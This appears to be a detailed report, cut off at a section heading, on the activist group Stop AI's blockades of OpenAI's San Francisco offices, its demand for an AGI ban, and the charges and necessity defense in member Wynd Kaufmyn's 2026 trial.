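# Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and the arrests and trials that followed

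## Who Stop AI is and what it demands

Stop AI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to impose a permanent, worldwide ban on developing AI that surpasses humans. Its members believe such AI will probably cause human extinction. Since September 2024 they have blocked roads and doors at the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and have let the police arrest them for it. They wanted a trial because they hoped to persuade a jury that the danger excused the trespass. In June 2026 a jury convicted one of them, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, and she went to jail in August.

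In this report, a blockade means obstructing a door or road, with bodies or a chain, so that others cannot pass. It is a form of civil disobedience, which is open, nonviolent lawbreaking for a political or moral end by people who accept arrest. Stop AI's civil disobedience is *indirect*, because its members break trespass law to protest against something else (direct civil disobedience means breaking the law one objects to). Prosecutors charged members with misdemeanors, lesser crimes punishable in California by a fine or up to a year in county jail.

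### Founders and members

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Both had earlier taken part in Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development and keeps its protests legal, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). They left over tactics. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, PauseAI US said its leadership had refused to let the two men take illegal actions such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. PauseAI US had good reason to distance itself from them at the time, because police were investigating a threat against OpenAI staff. But Morgan (2026), who interviewed Reichstadter, gives much the same account in *Inside the AI resistance*. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* says the group began as an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media. Derek Allen may be a third founder. A July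 2025 press release listed him as a cofounder (Stop AI, 2025), though in April the group had named only Kirchner and Reichstadter (Stop AI, 2025).

Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student, moved from Seattle to start the group, the public broadcaster KQED reported. He disappeared in November 2025, at age 27, after Stop AI expelled him.

Reichstadter, in his mid-forties, left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign. He has worked as a jeweler for 20 years, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. In 2022 he held a two-week hunger strike over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., over abortion rights. He held another hunger strike in September 2025, outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic. His standing in Stop AI is unclear, though he kept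 appearing with Kaufmyn. Morgan writes that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but Stop AI still listed him as a member in a press conference notice that November, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes him as affiliated in June 2026.

Kaufmyn taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. She was 68 when she was convicted, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026). She met the two founders at a protest in support of Palestine, started going to Stop AI meetings, and by February 2026 sat on its leadership council. She objects to AI partly because she objects to corporate power in general. "We have corporations running the world," she told Morgan.

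Matthew Hall, who goes by "Yakko", was elected leader in the autumn of 2025. He has tried to soften the group's tone because he thinks people who get too scared "just kind of shut down".

Stop AI is a very small group. Techdirt quotes a count by The Register, a technology news site, of four full-time members in Oakland and about 15 part-time volunteers, and describes the group as loosely organized volunteers with no formal nonprofit. The event page for the November 2025 press conference lists 18 attendees. Gazetteer SF, the only news outlet to answer the press release, counted about 20 members on the steps of City Hall on June 1, 2026, the morning Kaufmyn's trial began. About 20 people also gathered three weeks later, when she announced her sentence, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026).

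### The ban

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Stop AI's argument doesn't depend on such a system being conscious or hating anyone.

Stop AI sets out its demands most fully in an undated proposal that it had online in September 2025. It asks governments to "permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI". Governments would also shut down all work on general-purpose AI and destroy existing models. "General-purpose" covers anything as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the ban would now cover every leading chatbot.

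To enforce this, the group proposes a cap on computing power. Governments would start by destroying any neural network whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), roughly the amount the group gives for GPT-4. Because better algorithms get more out of the same computation, the group wants the cap to fall to 10¹², ten trillion times lower. The second figure looks like a mistake. Stop AI justifies it by comparison with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which it rates at 80 teraFLOPS. But teraFLOPS measure operations per second, while the cap is on total operations. A machine as fast as Watson would reach the cap in about an eightieth of a second. Taken literally, the rule would outlaw practically every neural network in commercial use. The group accepts that a quick phase-out might do great damage, but says that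 "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

The other demands include:

- disbanding companies, or divisions of companies, devoted to general-purpose AI;
- tracking computer hardware the way governments track supplies for nuclear weapons, and cutting off any company that tries to build general-purpose AI;
- a US federal agency staffed by experts with no stake in AI, all of whom must already believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible;
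- a complete ban on AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and the destruction of what exists;
- a right for each profession to vote AI tools out of its own work.

Asked whether it wants to ban all AI, the group answers "Not necessarily, just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive."

Stop AI wants a worldwide ban, but plans to win in the United States first, where it says all the leading companies are. It then plans to help people in China and Russia resist their own governments peacefully if those governments won't listen. The proposal contains no draft treaty, international inspectorate or penalty for a country that refuses.

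During 2025 the group's stated focus shifted from AGI to superintelligence. Its press releases that April and July were about AGI, under the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" By November, Hall was telling Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, that the aim was a "permanent global ban on the development of artificial super intelligence". In June 2026 the group called for a stop to both AGI and superintelligence. Before she entered jail that August, Kaufmyn called for a global ban on the race to superintelligence, according to International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity*.

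On paper, a ban on superintelligence alone is a much smaller demand, since it would spare the GPT-4-class models that the proposal would destroy. The members probably don't intend a smaller demand, because they think AGI would quickly turn into superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence has to cover AGI too. The definitions also overlap. Stop AI defines AGI as more intelligent and productive than any one human across all domains. That is about as high a bar as the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* sets for superintelligence, which is outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill Sanders and Casar put forward in September 2026, uses "superintelligence" for systems that merely "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which most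 people would call AGI.

Kaufmyn told Morgan that Stop AI now talks about surveillance, autonomous weapons, job losses and resource use as well as extinction, because "we don't want the message to be all doom."

### From extinction to the locked door

The proposal and an October 2024 press release, which an organizer posted with comments as *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), together give the group's reasoning. Half of it concerns AI:

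1. *Companies are trying to build AGI and may succeed soon.* The press release had AGI possibly arriving that same year. The organizer disagreed in the comments: "AGI in a year" made no sense, because a system would need a lot of trial and error to cope with the real world.
2. *Nobody can prove in advance that AGI will stay safe forever.* Experiments can't show it, because there is no AGI to test, and no mathematical model could capture everything that self-modifying machinery would do to its surroundings.
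3. *Extinction is therefore nearly certain.* The press release puts the probability above 99%.
4. *So nobody should build AGI, whatever its benefits.* A cure for cancer is not worth it without proof of safety.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody can prove it safe" to "it will almost certainly kill everyone". The organizer conceded that this was "a reasoning leap" and tried to supply the missing steps. The organizer argued that complex systems fail, and that over a long enough period the failures add up. Machine parts also thrive in conditions that would kill people, such as extreme temperatures and harsh chemicals. On this account, variants of hardware and code that bring about those conditions will survive and multiply, whatever goals the AGI started with, and no control mechanism can catch every such effect. One reader replied that only a fringe minority, even among people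 worried about AI, believes the 99% figure, and that putting it in bold would make the group easy to dismiss. The organizer broadly agreed with the criticism of the text. The press release itself cited expert surveys giving 14% and 30%, which the organizer thought the release had combined improperly.

Even if the long-run argument is right, it gives no reason to expect disaster by any particular date, because the failures build up "at some unknown rate". The group's public case is far more urgent. At the press conference on November 21, 2025, Kaufmyn spoke of "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". She was describing a risk, not making a prediction, but the long-run argument doesn't support that timeframe. For that, the group relies on forecasts by people such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and on a rule of caution. If five years pass without AGI,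 "then that is fine", whereas a mistake in the other direction is final. This reasoning leaves out the ban's drawbacks in the meantime. After Kirchner vanished, the group's adviser Remmelt Ellen objected to such dates, asking fellow activists in a post that Morgan quotes to "Stop with the 'AGI may kill us all by 2027' shit please."

The remaining steps are about politics and protest, and someone could accept everything above and still reject them:

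5. *Governments will not act unless the public forces them to.* The group cites a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. The organizer was frank that ticking a box in a poll takes little commitment and that most Americans probably don't feel strongly yet.
6. *Nonviolent disruption works.* Stop AI relies on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, from which it takes the figure that movements engaging 3.5% of a population have a very high success rate. That research is about toppling governments, as the proposal half admits. In the United States 3.5% is about 12 million people.
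7. *A small group can start at one company's gate.* The press release claimed that a few people repeatedly barricading offices and data centers could "very easily" stop AGI. The organizer hoped only to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and to draw attention.
8. *The law should excuse it.* Members would block the gate, go to jail, come back and block it again, then plead necessity, the defense that a crime was needed to prevent a greater harm. If they won, according to the press release, they might be able to block AI offices and data centers "to our heart's content". The organizer's comment was more modest: a win would at least leave them free to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances until the company stopped causing increasing harms.

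The organizer planned to base the plea on both the risk of extinction and harms that OpenAI was allegedly already causing, such as disinformation and deepfakes. Reichstadter put the claim more boldly in February 2025, just before he locked OpenAI's front door. "We have the right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action", he said, against "an imminent threat to our lives".

### Timeline

In the most recent event, police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on November 19, 2026, the day the company's shares began trading (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). The local news site Mission Local, which published the story, tagged it "stopai". *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) describes the protesters more broadly as AI researchers and community members. *Four Arrested as Anti-AI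 Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026), from the little-known outlet Focal News, reports four arrests and more than 100 demonstrators. That crowd would be about five times the size of Stop AI's own gatherings in June.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Stop AI begins its blockades at OpenAI's San Francisco offices |
| October 21, 2024 | Date the group announced for a sit-in at OpenAI's gate, 575 Florida Street |
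| February 22, 2025 | Members chain the doors of OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street; police detain several, including Kaufmyn and Reichstadter |
| September 1, 2025 | Reichstadter begins a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic |
| Autumn 2025 | Members elect Hall as leader |
| November 2025 | An investigator for the defense hands Altman a subpoena, a court-backed order to testify, on stage |
| November 21, 2025 | Kirchner misses a hearing and a judge issues a bench warrant for his arrest; OpenAI locks down its offices the same day |
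| December 4, 2025 | Police arrest Reichstadter at OpenAI for allegedly violating a stay-away order, which barred him from the premises |
| December 2025 | The court quashes (cancels) the Altman subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF |
| June 1, 2026 | Kaufmyn appears in court for trial, the first member to stand trial in San Francisco |
| June 9, 2026 | The San Francisco District Attorney announces her conviction on four misdemeanor counts |
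| June 22, 2026 | Kaufmyn announces a 14-day jail sentence, of which she expects to serve seven days |
| August 14, 2026 | Kaufmyn enters jail |
| November 19, 2026 | Police arrest protesters at Anthropic's headquarters |

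## The first blockades, September and October 2024

Stop AI began by blockading OpenAI's San Francisco offices three times in less than six weeks, each time on a weekday. The group listed the blockades in a notice inviting supporters to a trial it expected in January 2025.

### The road and the gate

On Thursday, September 12, 2024, Stop AI members blocked the road in front of OpenAI's office at 1515 Third Street. They blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street, on Tuesday, September 24, and again on Monday, October 21. In a notice, Stop AI named Kirchner and Reichstadter as the defendants for all three actions. The notice covers only the two men due in court, so other people may have sat down with them. It doesn't give the length of any blockade or describe the arrests.

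Stop AI published its plan for October 21 a week ahead. The sit-in at the Florida Street gate would start at noon, and members would return after each arrest until a judge kept them in jail to await trial. The organizer who posted the press release under the title *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* added that the group would refuse to work with any activist who wasn't committed to nonviolence.

That organizer posted under the name Remmelt, and is almost certainly Remmelt Ellen, the adviser who later objected to talk of extinction by 2027. On October 15, between the second and third blockades, Remmelt wrote that "catch and release" was "what's happening right now", meaning that police were arresting the protesters and soon letting them go. Remmelt expected this to change as the blockades continued, and it did. By the January notice, Kirchner and Reichstadter had a trial date covering all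 three actions. It isn't clear whether officers had cited them on the spot or booked them into jail before releasing them.

The group didn't keep up the pace it had promised. Its next known blockade came on February 22, 2025, four months after the October sit-in, when members chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters. There may have been others in between, because KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* quotes Reichstadter as later speaking of "the actions that we took from October to February". But his dates leave out both September blockades, so he was either speaking loosely or referring to only some of the actions.

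The only known event from those months was a legal two-hour protest that Stop AI held at 1455 Third Street on Friday, January 10, 2025, timed for the end of the working day. In its invitation, Stop AI promised that nobody would block a road or an entrance and wrote, "We just plan to hold signs." The event page lists 18 attendees.

### The trial date of January 6, 2025

Stop AI posted a notice that the trial of Kirchner and Reichstadter was due to start at 9 a.m. on January 6 at the courthouse at 850 Bryant Street, but warned supporters that the court would probably postpone it until late January. The page lists five attendees, fewer than a third as many as for the legal protest four days later.

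No trial took place that January. KQED reported that the two men still faced charges over the 2024 protests when they returned to OpenAI's doors in February. By autumn Stop AI had announced a trial for November 21, 2025, with Kaufmyn as a third defendant. The start moved to December 5 and then to January 29, 2026. Kaufmyn went on trial in June 2026, 17 months after the original date. Gazetteer SF reported that she was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, so no jury there had yet heard a case about the 2024 blockades. Her trial wasn't about them either, since the San Francisco District Attorney's announcement of her conviction describes only the events of February 22, 2025. In December 2025 Kirchner and Reichstadter were still awaiting trial over protests that had begun in 2024, and it is unclear what prosecutors did with the 2024 charges after that.

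The group had settled on the necessity plea before the October sit-in, although Remmelt noted that climate activists had tried it "with mixed results". The January notice to supporters left out the present-day harms that Remmelt had wanted in the plea. Its only justification for the blockades was that "OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone".

The necessity defense requires immediate harm, and the group's organizers disagreed about how soon extinction might come. Five days before the October sit-in, the forum user Vasco Grilo put the probability of human extinction over the next ten years below one in a million. Remmelt replied three days later, in the thread under *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, "You and I actually agree on this with respect to AI developments." Remmelt expected AI companies to do growing harm that would end in extinction much later. That view supports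 a defense based on deepfakes and lost jobs much better than one based on imminent extinction, and a prosecutor could have used the exchange at trial.

### Whether to blockade at all

Remmelt had posted the press release on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry about AI, but the post ended up with a score of minus 13. Several readers admired the protesters' courage but disliked the text. One pointed out that the 14% chance of extinction the press release attributed to experts was an average, pulled up by a minority of very worried respondents, and that the median answer in that survey was 5%. Remmelt conceded the mistake.

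A user called MaxRa objected to the timing of the tactic. MaxRa thought that a blockade would bring ridicule because the public saw no immediate danger from AI, and that it would be better to wait until AI had done some concrete harm, when reporters would be more sympathetic. Remmelt answered that the harm had already started, and listed the use of copyrighted work to train models, the replacement of creative workers, disinformation, and the environmental cost of computing. Remmelt acknowledged that none of these was the sort of single, visible accident that MaxRa had in mind.

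The argument continued on LessWrong, a related forum where AI risk is a main subject and where Remmelt had also posted *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. One reader wrote that blockades made the cause look "low-status, unintelligent, lazy, and uninformed" to people in Silicon Valley. Another replied with the theory of Roger Hallam, a British climate activist known for disruptive protest. According to Hallam, someone who says "I support the cause but hate the methods" has already given the protesters the approval they need. He argues that general disapproval also helps, because it filters out passive supporters and attracts the few who will take risks. If the authorities ignore the protests, the theory goes, the movement grows unchecked, and if they overreact, it grows through public sympathy.

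San Francisco's authorities avoided the dilemma. Police let the protesters go, prosecutors filed misdemeanor charges, and the cases went from one court date to the next for more than a year. As a result, the group could not block the gate freely, but it also had no outrage to rally people around. Stop AI's gatherings stayed about the same size, from the 18 people listed for the sign-holding protest in January 2025 to about 20 on the steps of City Hall in June 2026. Hallam's theory may still hold for larger movements, but it depends on growth that Stop AI never achieved.

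Remmelt made a simpler case for the blockades, arguing that climate, civil rights and feminist campaigners had used cheap civil disobedience to gradually draw in more people and increase the pressure on institutions. Remmelt preferred to copy them rather than rely on "fragile cost-effectiveness estimates". Asked for a fuller account of how the blockades would lead to a ban, Remmelt said there was no time to write one because Remmelt and Kirchner were both overwhelmed by work and problems with their living situations.

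### What an acquittal could achieve

Stop AI had said in its press release that it hoped a win in court would leave members free to block AI offices as often as they liked. A forum user named Jason, a former appeals court law clerk, explained why it probably wouldn't. Jason hadn't looked up California law and told the group to consult a criminal defense lawyer there.

Jason doubted that there would be a trial, because police and prosecutors usually find it easier to release isolated protesters who haven't been violent or done much damage. Remmelt agreed that protesters were being released, but would be very surprised if that continued once members kept coming back. Remmelt saw an advantage either way. If the worst penalty was a night in jail, the blockades would be easier to continue. Remmelt was right about the charges, but the 2024 blockades led to a trial date and no trial that year or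 the next, which fits Jason's doubt.

The larger problem was that an acquittal decides only one case. Rules that bind other judges come mainly from appeals courts, and generally only from the opinions those courts choose to publish as precedent. Some appeals courts don't publish about 90% of their decisions as precedent. Even in a published opinion, only the part needed to decide the case is binding. A Stop AI acquittal would never have reached an appeals court, because prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal and defendants generally can't appeal a judgment in their own favor. To get a binding ruling on necessity, the group would have had to lose at trial and then win on appeal, in courts that Jason said were not known for speed.

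An acquittal might not have stopped the same prosecutors from charging the same people again over a later blockade. Courts sometimes bar a party from reopening an issue it has already lost, a rule called issue preclusion. Jason warned that the rule doesn't always apply to the government as it would to a private party, and thought this made sense in criminal cases, because the government can't appeal an acquittal. The rule would also be hard to apply because a later blockade would be a new act, and jurors who return a verdict of "not guilty" don't say whether they accepted the necessity plea or doubted some other part of the case.

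A win in one case could still influence later ones. A defense lawyer can ask a judge to follow another judge's ruling, and a prosecutor who has lost once may decide not to file the next case. Jason considered this a valid strategy for activists. It works best where there is little binding precedent on the question and the other side has a lot to lose. Remmelt, who had been skeptical of winning "a free pass every time", thanked Jason for the explanation. The more modest hope of influencing later cases was reasonable, since a district attorney might hesitate to keep prosecuting people whom juries keep acquitting.

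The jury convicted Kaufmyn, and David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal who supports her, said it had rejected her necessity defense, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta To "Regain Your Humanity"*. The conviction meant she could appeal, which she could not have done if acquitted.

### Removal, the sidewalk and lawsuits

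Jason pointed out that even if a binding ruling found that the protesters had committed no crime, police or OpenAI could still remove them, and that many places let a property owner use reasonable force against a trespasser. Remmelt didn't mind the police removing them: "Getting moved around by police is part of the process of doing the protests."

Remmelt thought the group could answer a claim of trespass because the gate at the Florida Street office, which OpenAI shared with other tenants, appeared to open directly onto the public sidewalk. This was only an impression, which Remmelt said Kirchner could correct. Remmelt expected data centers to be different, with members on private land facing private guards. If the protesters were on public ground, that would have weakened a trespass charge over the two Florida Street blockades, but it would have helped less against a complaint that they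 were obstructing the entrance, as they intended to. There was no trial over those blockades, so no jury had to decide whether the protesters were on public ground.

In February 2025, officers told protesters at the Third Street headquarters that they were on private property and could protest on the public sidewalk a few feet away, according to the prosecutors' account in CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). The protesters refused to move. The offer let prosecutors argue that the city had left room for the protest and that the members had chosen to trespass anyway. This doesn't prove Remmelt wrong about Florida Street, which was a different building, but Jason's broader warning that a small group would struggle to blockade a company headquarters without trespassing proved correct.

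Jason also raised the risk that OpenAI or someone else might sue for damages or some other remedy. Remmelt hadn't thought of this, and wasn't sure whether to treat it as a serious danger to the American organizers or as "a great opportunity" to make the case against OpenAI in public. Remmelt added that Kirchner had no money to hand over. No such suit seems to have followed. When KQED described the members' legal position more than a year later, it mentioned only the criminal case.

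Neither of them mentioned court orders, which can bar a defendant from a building before a verdict. By December 2025 a judge had barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises, and he was in the county jail without bond, accused of going back. This was almost 14 months after the October 2024 press release predicted that repeated blockades would end with members in jail awaiting trial.

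## The chained doors of 22 February 2025 and the four charges

Kaufmyn's jury trial arose from a blockade of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco's Mission Bay district on the afternoon of Saturday, February 22, 2025. Stop AI members chained the front doors shut and sat in front of them, staying after police offered to let the protest continue on the sidewalk. Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanors, which overlapped a good deal but required different proof.

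### The afternoon at Third Street

Stop AI advertised "a legal protest" from 2 to 4 p.m. at 1455 Third Street, where members had held signs six weeks earlier. Unlike the January invitation, this one didn't rule out blocking an entrance. Before the protest, the group said that at least six people would risk arrest "by sitting down in front of OpenAI's doors", according to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Supporters could presumably still take part legally by holding signs. The event page lists 72 sign-ups, four times the January figure, though sign-ups are a poor guide to attendance.

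Stop AI called the event "Justice For Suchir", and half of the invitation was about Suchir Balaji rather than extinction. Balaji, a former OpenAI employee, had accused the company in a New York Times article of breaking copyright law. He died in his San Francisco apartment in November 2024, a month after the article came out, and the county's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. Stop AI asserted that someone had killed him, citing doubts raised by an investigator his parents had hired. It demanded an FBI investigation and federal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

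The rest of the invitation repeated the group's usual case for closing OpenAI and banning AGI, with new numbers. Stop AI cited a poll in which 2,700 AI researchers put the chance of extinction from AGI at 19%. It attributed an estimate of 50% to Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, although KQED later reported that members often quote him as saying 20%. The group also wrote that Altman had said AGI would arrive in 2025.

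KQED reporter Brian Krans photographed the protest and recorded how the blockade began. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn, "We're gonna lock the doors now to this company", and invited anyone who objected to OpenAI's work to join "this act of civil disobedience". Reichstadter told the crowd that what went on inside was "not a legitimate business". He then ran a steel chain through the handles of the front door, locked it, and sat down in front with others.

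The San Francisco District Attorney summarized the rest from the evidence at trial. OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove the protesters. Officers told them they were on private property and offered them the sidewalk a few feet away, but the protesters refused. The police cited them, and someone cut the chain off the door.

### Where the accounts differ

Levy wrote in November 2025, nine months after the event, that three members had chained themselves to the doors. This is probably a mistake. Krans described Reichstadter putting the chain through the handles, and the prosecutors described a chained door with people sitting in front of it. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* also describes the protesters locking the doors. Levy also misdated the event to 2024.

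The accounts also vary on whether the police arrested anyone. Fox LA, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported three arrests for trespassing, and Gazetteer SF also wrote that Kaufmyn was arrested. KQED wrote that police detained several people, including Kaufmyn and Reichstadter, while the District Attorney's office used the word "cited". These accounts can all be true, because California police often release people arrested for a misdemeanor with a citation, a written notice to appear in court, instead of taking them to jail. That is probably what happened here, since none of the accounts mentions anyone spending that night in a cell.

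If three people were arrested, that was half the number the group had said would risk arrest. Kirchner may have been the third, because he was later a co-defendant of Kaufmyn and Reichstadter. However, he also faced charges over the 2024 blockades.

The chain probably didn't keep anyone from work. Levy said the aim was to stop employees from getting to their jobs, but KQED reported that the offices were closed because it was a Saturday. Someone acting for OpenAI noticed the blockade and called 911, so there may have been guards or a few weekend staff inside. No known account identifies an employee who tried to get in and couldn't. The 2024 blockades had all fallen on weekdays, when they were more likely to obstruct the company, although a Saturday was better for a rally.

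The defendants did not argue that they had blocked an empty office. According to KQED, all three "readily admit they prevented business operations at OpenAI as charged". They wanted the trial to be about whether they had been right to do it, and that argument would have undercut their aim.

### What prosecutors had to prove

California law makes it a specific crime to physically block the entrance to a health care facility, a place of worship or a school. Pazin (2021) listed this crime in *Vaccine Access Enforcement Authorities*, for police who might face protests at vaccination sites. That law doesn't cover company offices, so the prosecutors used more general laws on trespass and public order. The section numbers below refer to the California Penal Code.

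| Charge | What prosecutors had to prove | Facts that fit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a business, 602.1(a) | The defendant intentionally interfered with a lawful business open to the public by obstructing or intimidating people trying to do business there, and refused to leave when the owner, the owner's agent or police acting at their request asked | The sit-in at the chained door, OpenAI's 911 call, the refusal to move | 90 days in jail, a $400 fine, or both |
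| Trespass with intent to interfere, 602(k) | The defendant willfully entered land in order to injure property or property rights, or intending to interfere with, obstruct or injure a lawful business there | The plan to sit at the doors, Kirchner's announcement, the chain | Six months in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both |
| Unlawful assembly, 407 and 408 | The defendant took part in a gathering of two or more people who had assembled to commit a crime, or to do something lawful in a violent way | Several people blocking the door together on private property | Six months in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both |
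| Refusal to disperse, 409 | The defendant was at a riot, rout or unlawful assembly, a public officer lawfully ordered people to disperse, and the defendant willfully stayed | The officers' instructions and the refusal to move | Six months in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both |

Only section 602.1 sets its own penalty; the other sections just make the conduct a misdemeanor. Shouse Law, a California defense firm, gives the maximum for section 409 as six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, the state's default for misdemeanors without their own penalty. The same default should apply to sections 602(k) and 408. No single charge therefore carried the year in jail that Gazetteer SF said Kaufmyn could face. A year would have required two consecutive six-month terms.

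None of the four charges required proof that Kaufmyn had handled the chain. The District Attorney's headline describes her as "chaining doors", but KQED reported that Reichstadter did that. The prosecutors' own summary places her among the people who sat in front of the door and refused to move, which was enough for the charges.

**Interfering with a business** was the least serious charge and the hardest to fit to the facts. It applies to a business "open to the public", which describes a shop better than a corporate headquarters. The defendant must also have obstructed or intimidated people trying to carry on business, or their customers. The offices were closed, so it isn't obvious who those people were. Kaufmyn's public admission that she had prevented business operations would have made both objections harder to argue.

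The section also has a free speech exemption for people whose conduct on the premises is protected by the state or federal constitution. That exemption was already in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 660* (2017), and the legal information site FindLaw shows the same text in force in January 2025, the month before the blockade. A defendant could argue that she was on the premises for a political protest, which the Constitution protects. A prosecutor could answer that the charge punishes obstruction, which the Constitution does not protect.

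The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts, but her lawyer said that the judge dismissed the count with the exemption "because of first amendment issues". The exemption probably played a part, since the provisions behind the other three charges have no such clause, but this is a guess because the lawyer did not mention it in that remark.

**Trespass with intent to interfere** avoids most of those difficulties because it depends on what the defendant meant to do when she entered the property. The business doesn't have to be open to the public, nobody has to ask the trespasser to leave, and the interference doesn't have to succeed, so a blockade of an empty building could qualify. Stop AI had made the intent easy to prove by announcing that people would sit at the doors. Kirchner then said through his bullhorn that they would "try to prevent them from building that AGI system".

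Reichstadter's claim that OpenAI was not a legitimate business bears on one element of the offense, since the law protects only a *lawful* business. It fails as a legal argument because Stop AI was demanding that the government ban the development of AGI, and a ban would be unnecessary if the work were already illegal. His claim was a moral one and belonged in the necessity defense.

**Unlawful assembly.** Section 407 defines an unlawful assembly, and section 408 makes it a crime to take part in one. The District Attorney's announcement cites only section 407, which covers two or more people who assemble "to do an unlawful act", or who do something lawful in a "violent, boisterous, or tumultuous manner". Read literally, the second part of the definition could make it a crime to attend a noisy rally.

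The Supreme Court of California ruled out that reading in *In re Brown* (1973). The case arose from a rally of about 1,000 people at San Francisco State College in January 1969, during a student strike. Police surrounded the crowd and arrested more than 400. The court held that the First Amendment protects a gathering for a lawful purpose, however loud, unless it is violent or poses a clear and present danger of imminent violence.

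That protection didn't help Stop AI much, because the court didn't require violence under the first part of the definition. An "unlawful act" means conduct that state law makes a crime, so Stop AI's commitment to nonviolence was not a defense if its members had gathered to trespass. But the charge depended on an underlying crime. If the trespass was excused, the sit-in was a peaceful gathering for a lawful purpose, and prosecutors would have had to show violence or an immediate danger of it.

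**Refusal to disperse.** The District Attorney's office called this charge refusal to disperse "at a riot". Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2686. Refusal to Disperse* (2025), the standard jury instruction for the offense, a riot involves force, or threats of force that people can carry out immediately. Neither the prosecutors' summary nor KQED's report describes force or such threats. But the offense also covers unlawful assemblies, and the charge must have rested on that.

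The instruction doesn't require police to use particular words, but they must make clear that they are acting officially and ordering people to leave the area, and they must ensure that people hear them. At San Francisco State, many in the crowd apparently never heard the order, and the jury acquitted the protesters of failing to disperse. Kaufmyn would almost certainly have heard an officer speaking to a few people sitting at a door.

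She had a better argument about what the officers said. According to the prosecutors' summary, officers told the protesters to move a few feet and carry on, which is not obviously the same as ordering them to disperse. But the summary is short and may leave out a formal order, and the jury was evidently satisfied that officers had given one.

This offense can apply to more people than the others because prosecutors don't have to prove that a defendant took part in the unlawful assembly, only that she willfully remained there after the order. A supporter who had come to hold a sign could in principle have committed it by staying beside the sit-in. The officers' offer gave such people a place to stand without risking this charge.

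### Why the sidewalk offer mattered

The police offered to let the protesters continue on the sidewalk, where they could have kept their signs, their chants and Kirchner's bullhorn within a few feet of the people they wanted to reach. They would have lost only the chain and their place in front of it. Their refusal made it much harder to argue that the city was prosecuting them for their speech.

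The Supreme Court of California had relied on a similar distinction in *In re Brown*. It held that the state cannot ban loud shouting just because it disturbs people, but can ban shouting meant "to disrupt rather than communicate". The court was ruling on noise, so the decision doesn't settle what protesters may do at a private door. But the distinction fits a padlock even better than shouting, because shouting can persuade people while it disrupts them, and a locked door keeps people out whether or not they have heard the message.

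Pazin, who headed law enforcement at California's emergency services office, had asked police across the state to draw the same distinction in 2021. His memo listed laws they could use to keep vaccination sites open, including those behind three of Kaufmyn's four charges: trespass with intent to interfere, unlawful assembly and refusal to disperse. He warned officers not to use any of them to suppress protected expression, including opposition to vaccines. The officers at OpenAI did what the memo recommends, clearing an entrance while leaving the protest alone, though there is no sign that they had it in mind.

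The offer also gave the prosecutors evidence. The charge of interfering with a business requires that a person refuse to leave after the owner, or police acting for the owner, ask them to go, and OpenAI had asked in its 911 call for the protesters to be removed. The refusal showed that Kaufmyn stayed on purpose. She could not claim she was unsure where the private property began, because the officers had told her.

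Stop AI could hardly have accepted the police's offer to let its members protest on the sidewalk. They had come back to obstruct the company because they didn't think signs were enough, and moving to the sidewalk would have repeated the January protest. Whether they were entitled to obstruct the company anyway depended on the necessity defense.

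## What the necessity defense requires in California

A defendant who pleads necessity admits breaking the law and argues that the court should excuse the crime because it prevented something worse. The classic examples are physical emergencies, such as prisoners escaping from a burning jail or a lost hiker taking food from a cabin to survive. No California statute creates the defense. Judges developed it case by case, mostly after a 1974 ruling on a prison escape, and in 1985 one appeals court left open whether California law recognized it. Judges treat the defense as a narrow exception, and those in California have repeatedly refused to extend it to political protest.

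### The six elements

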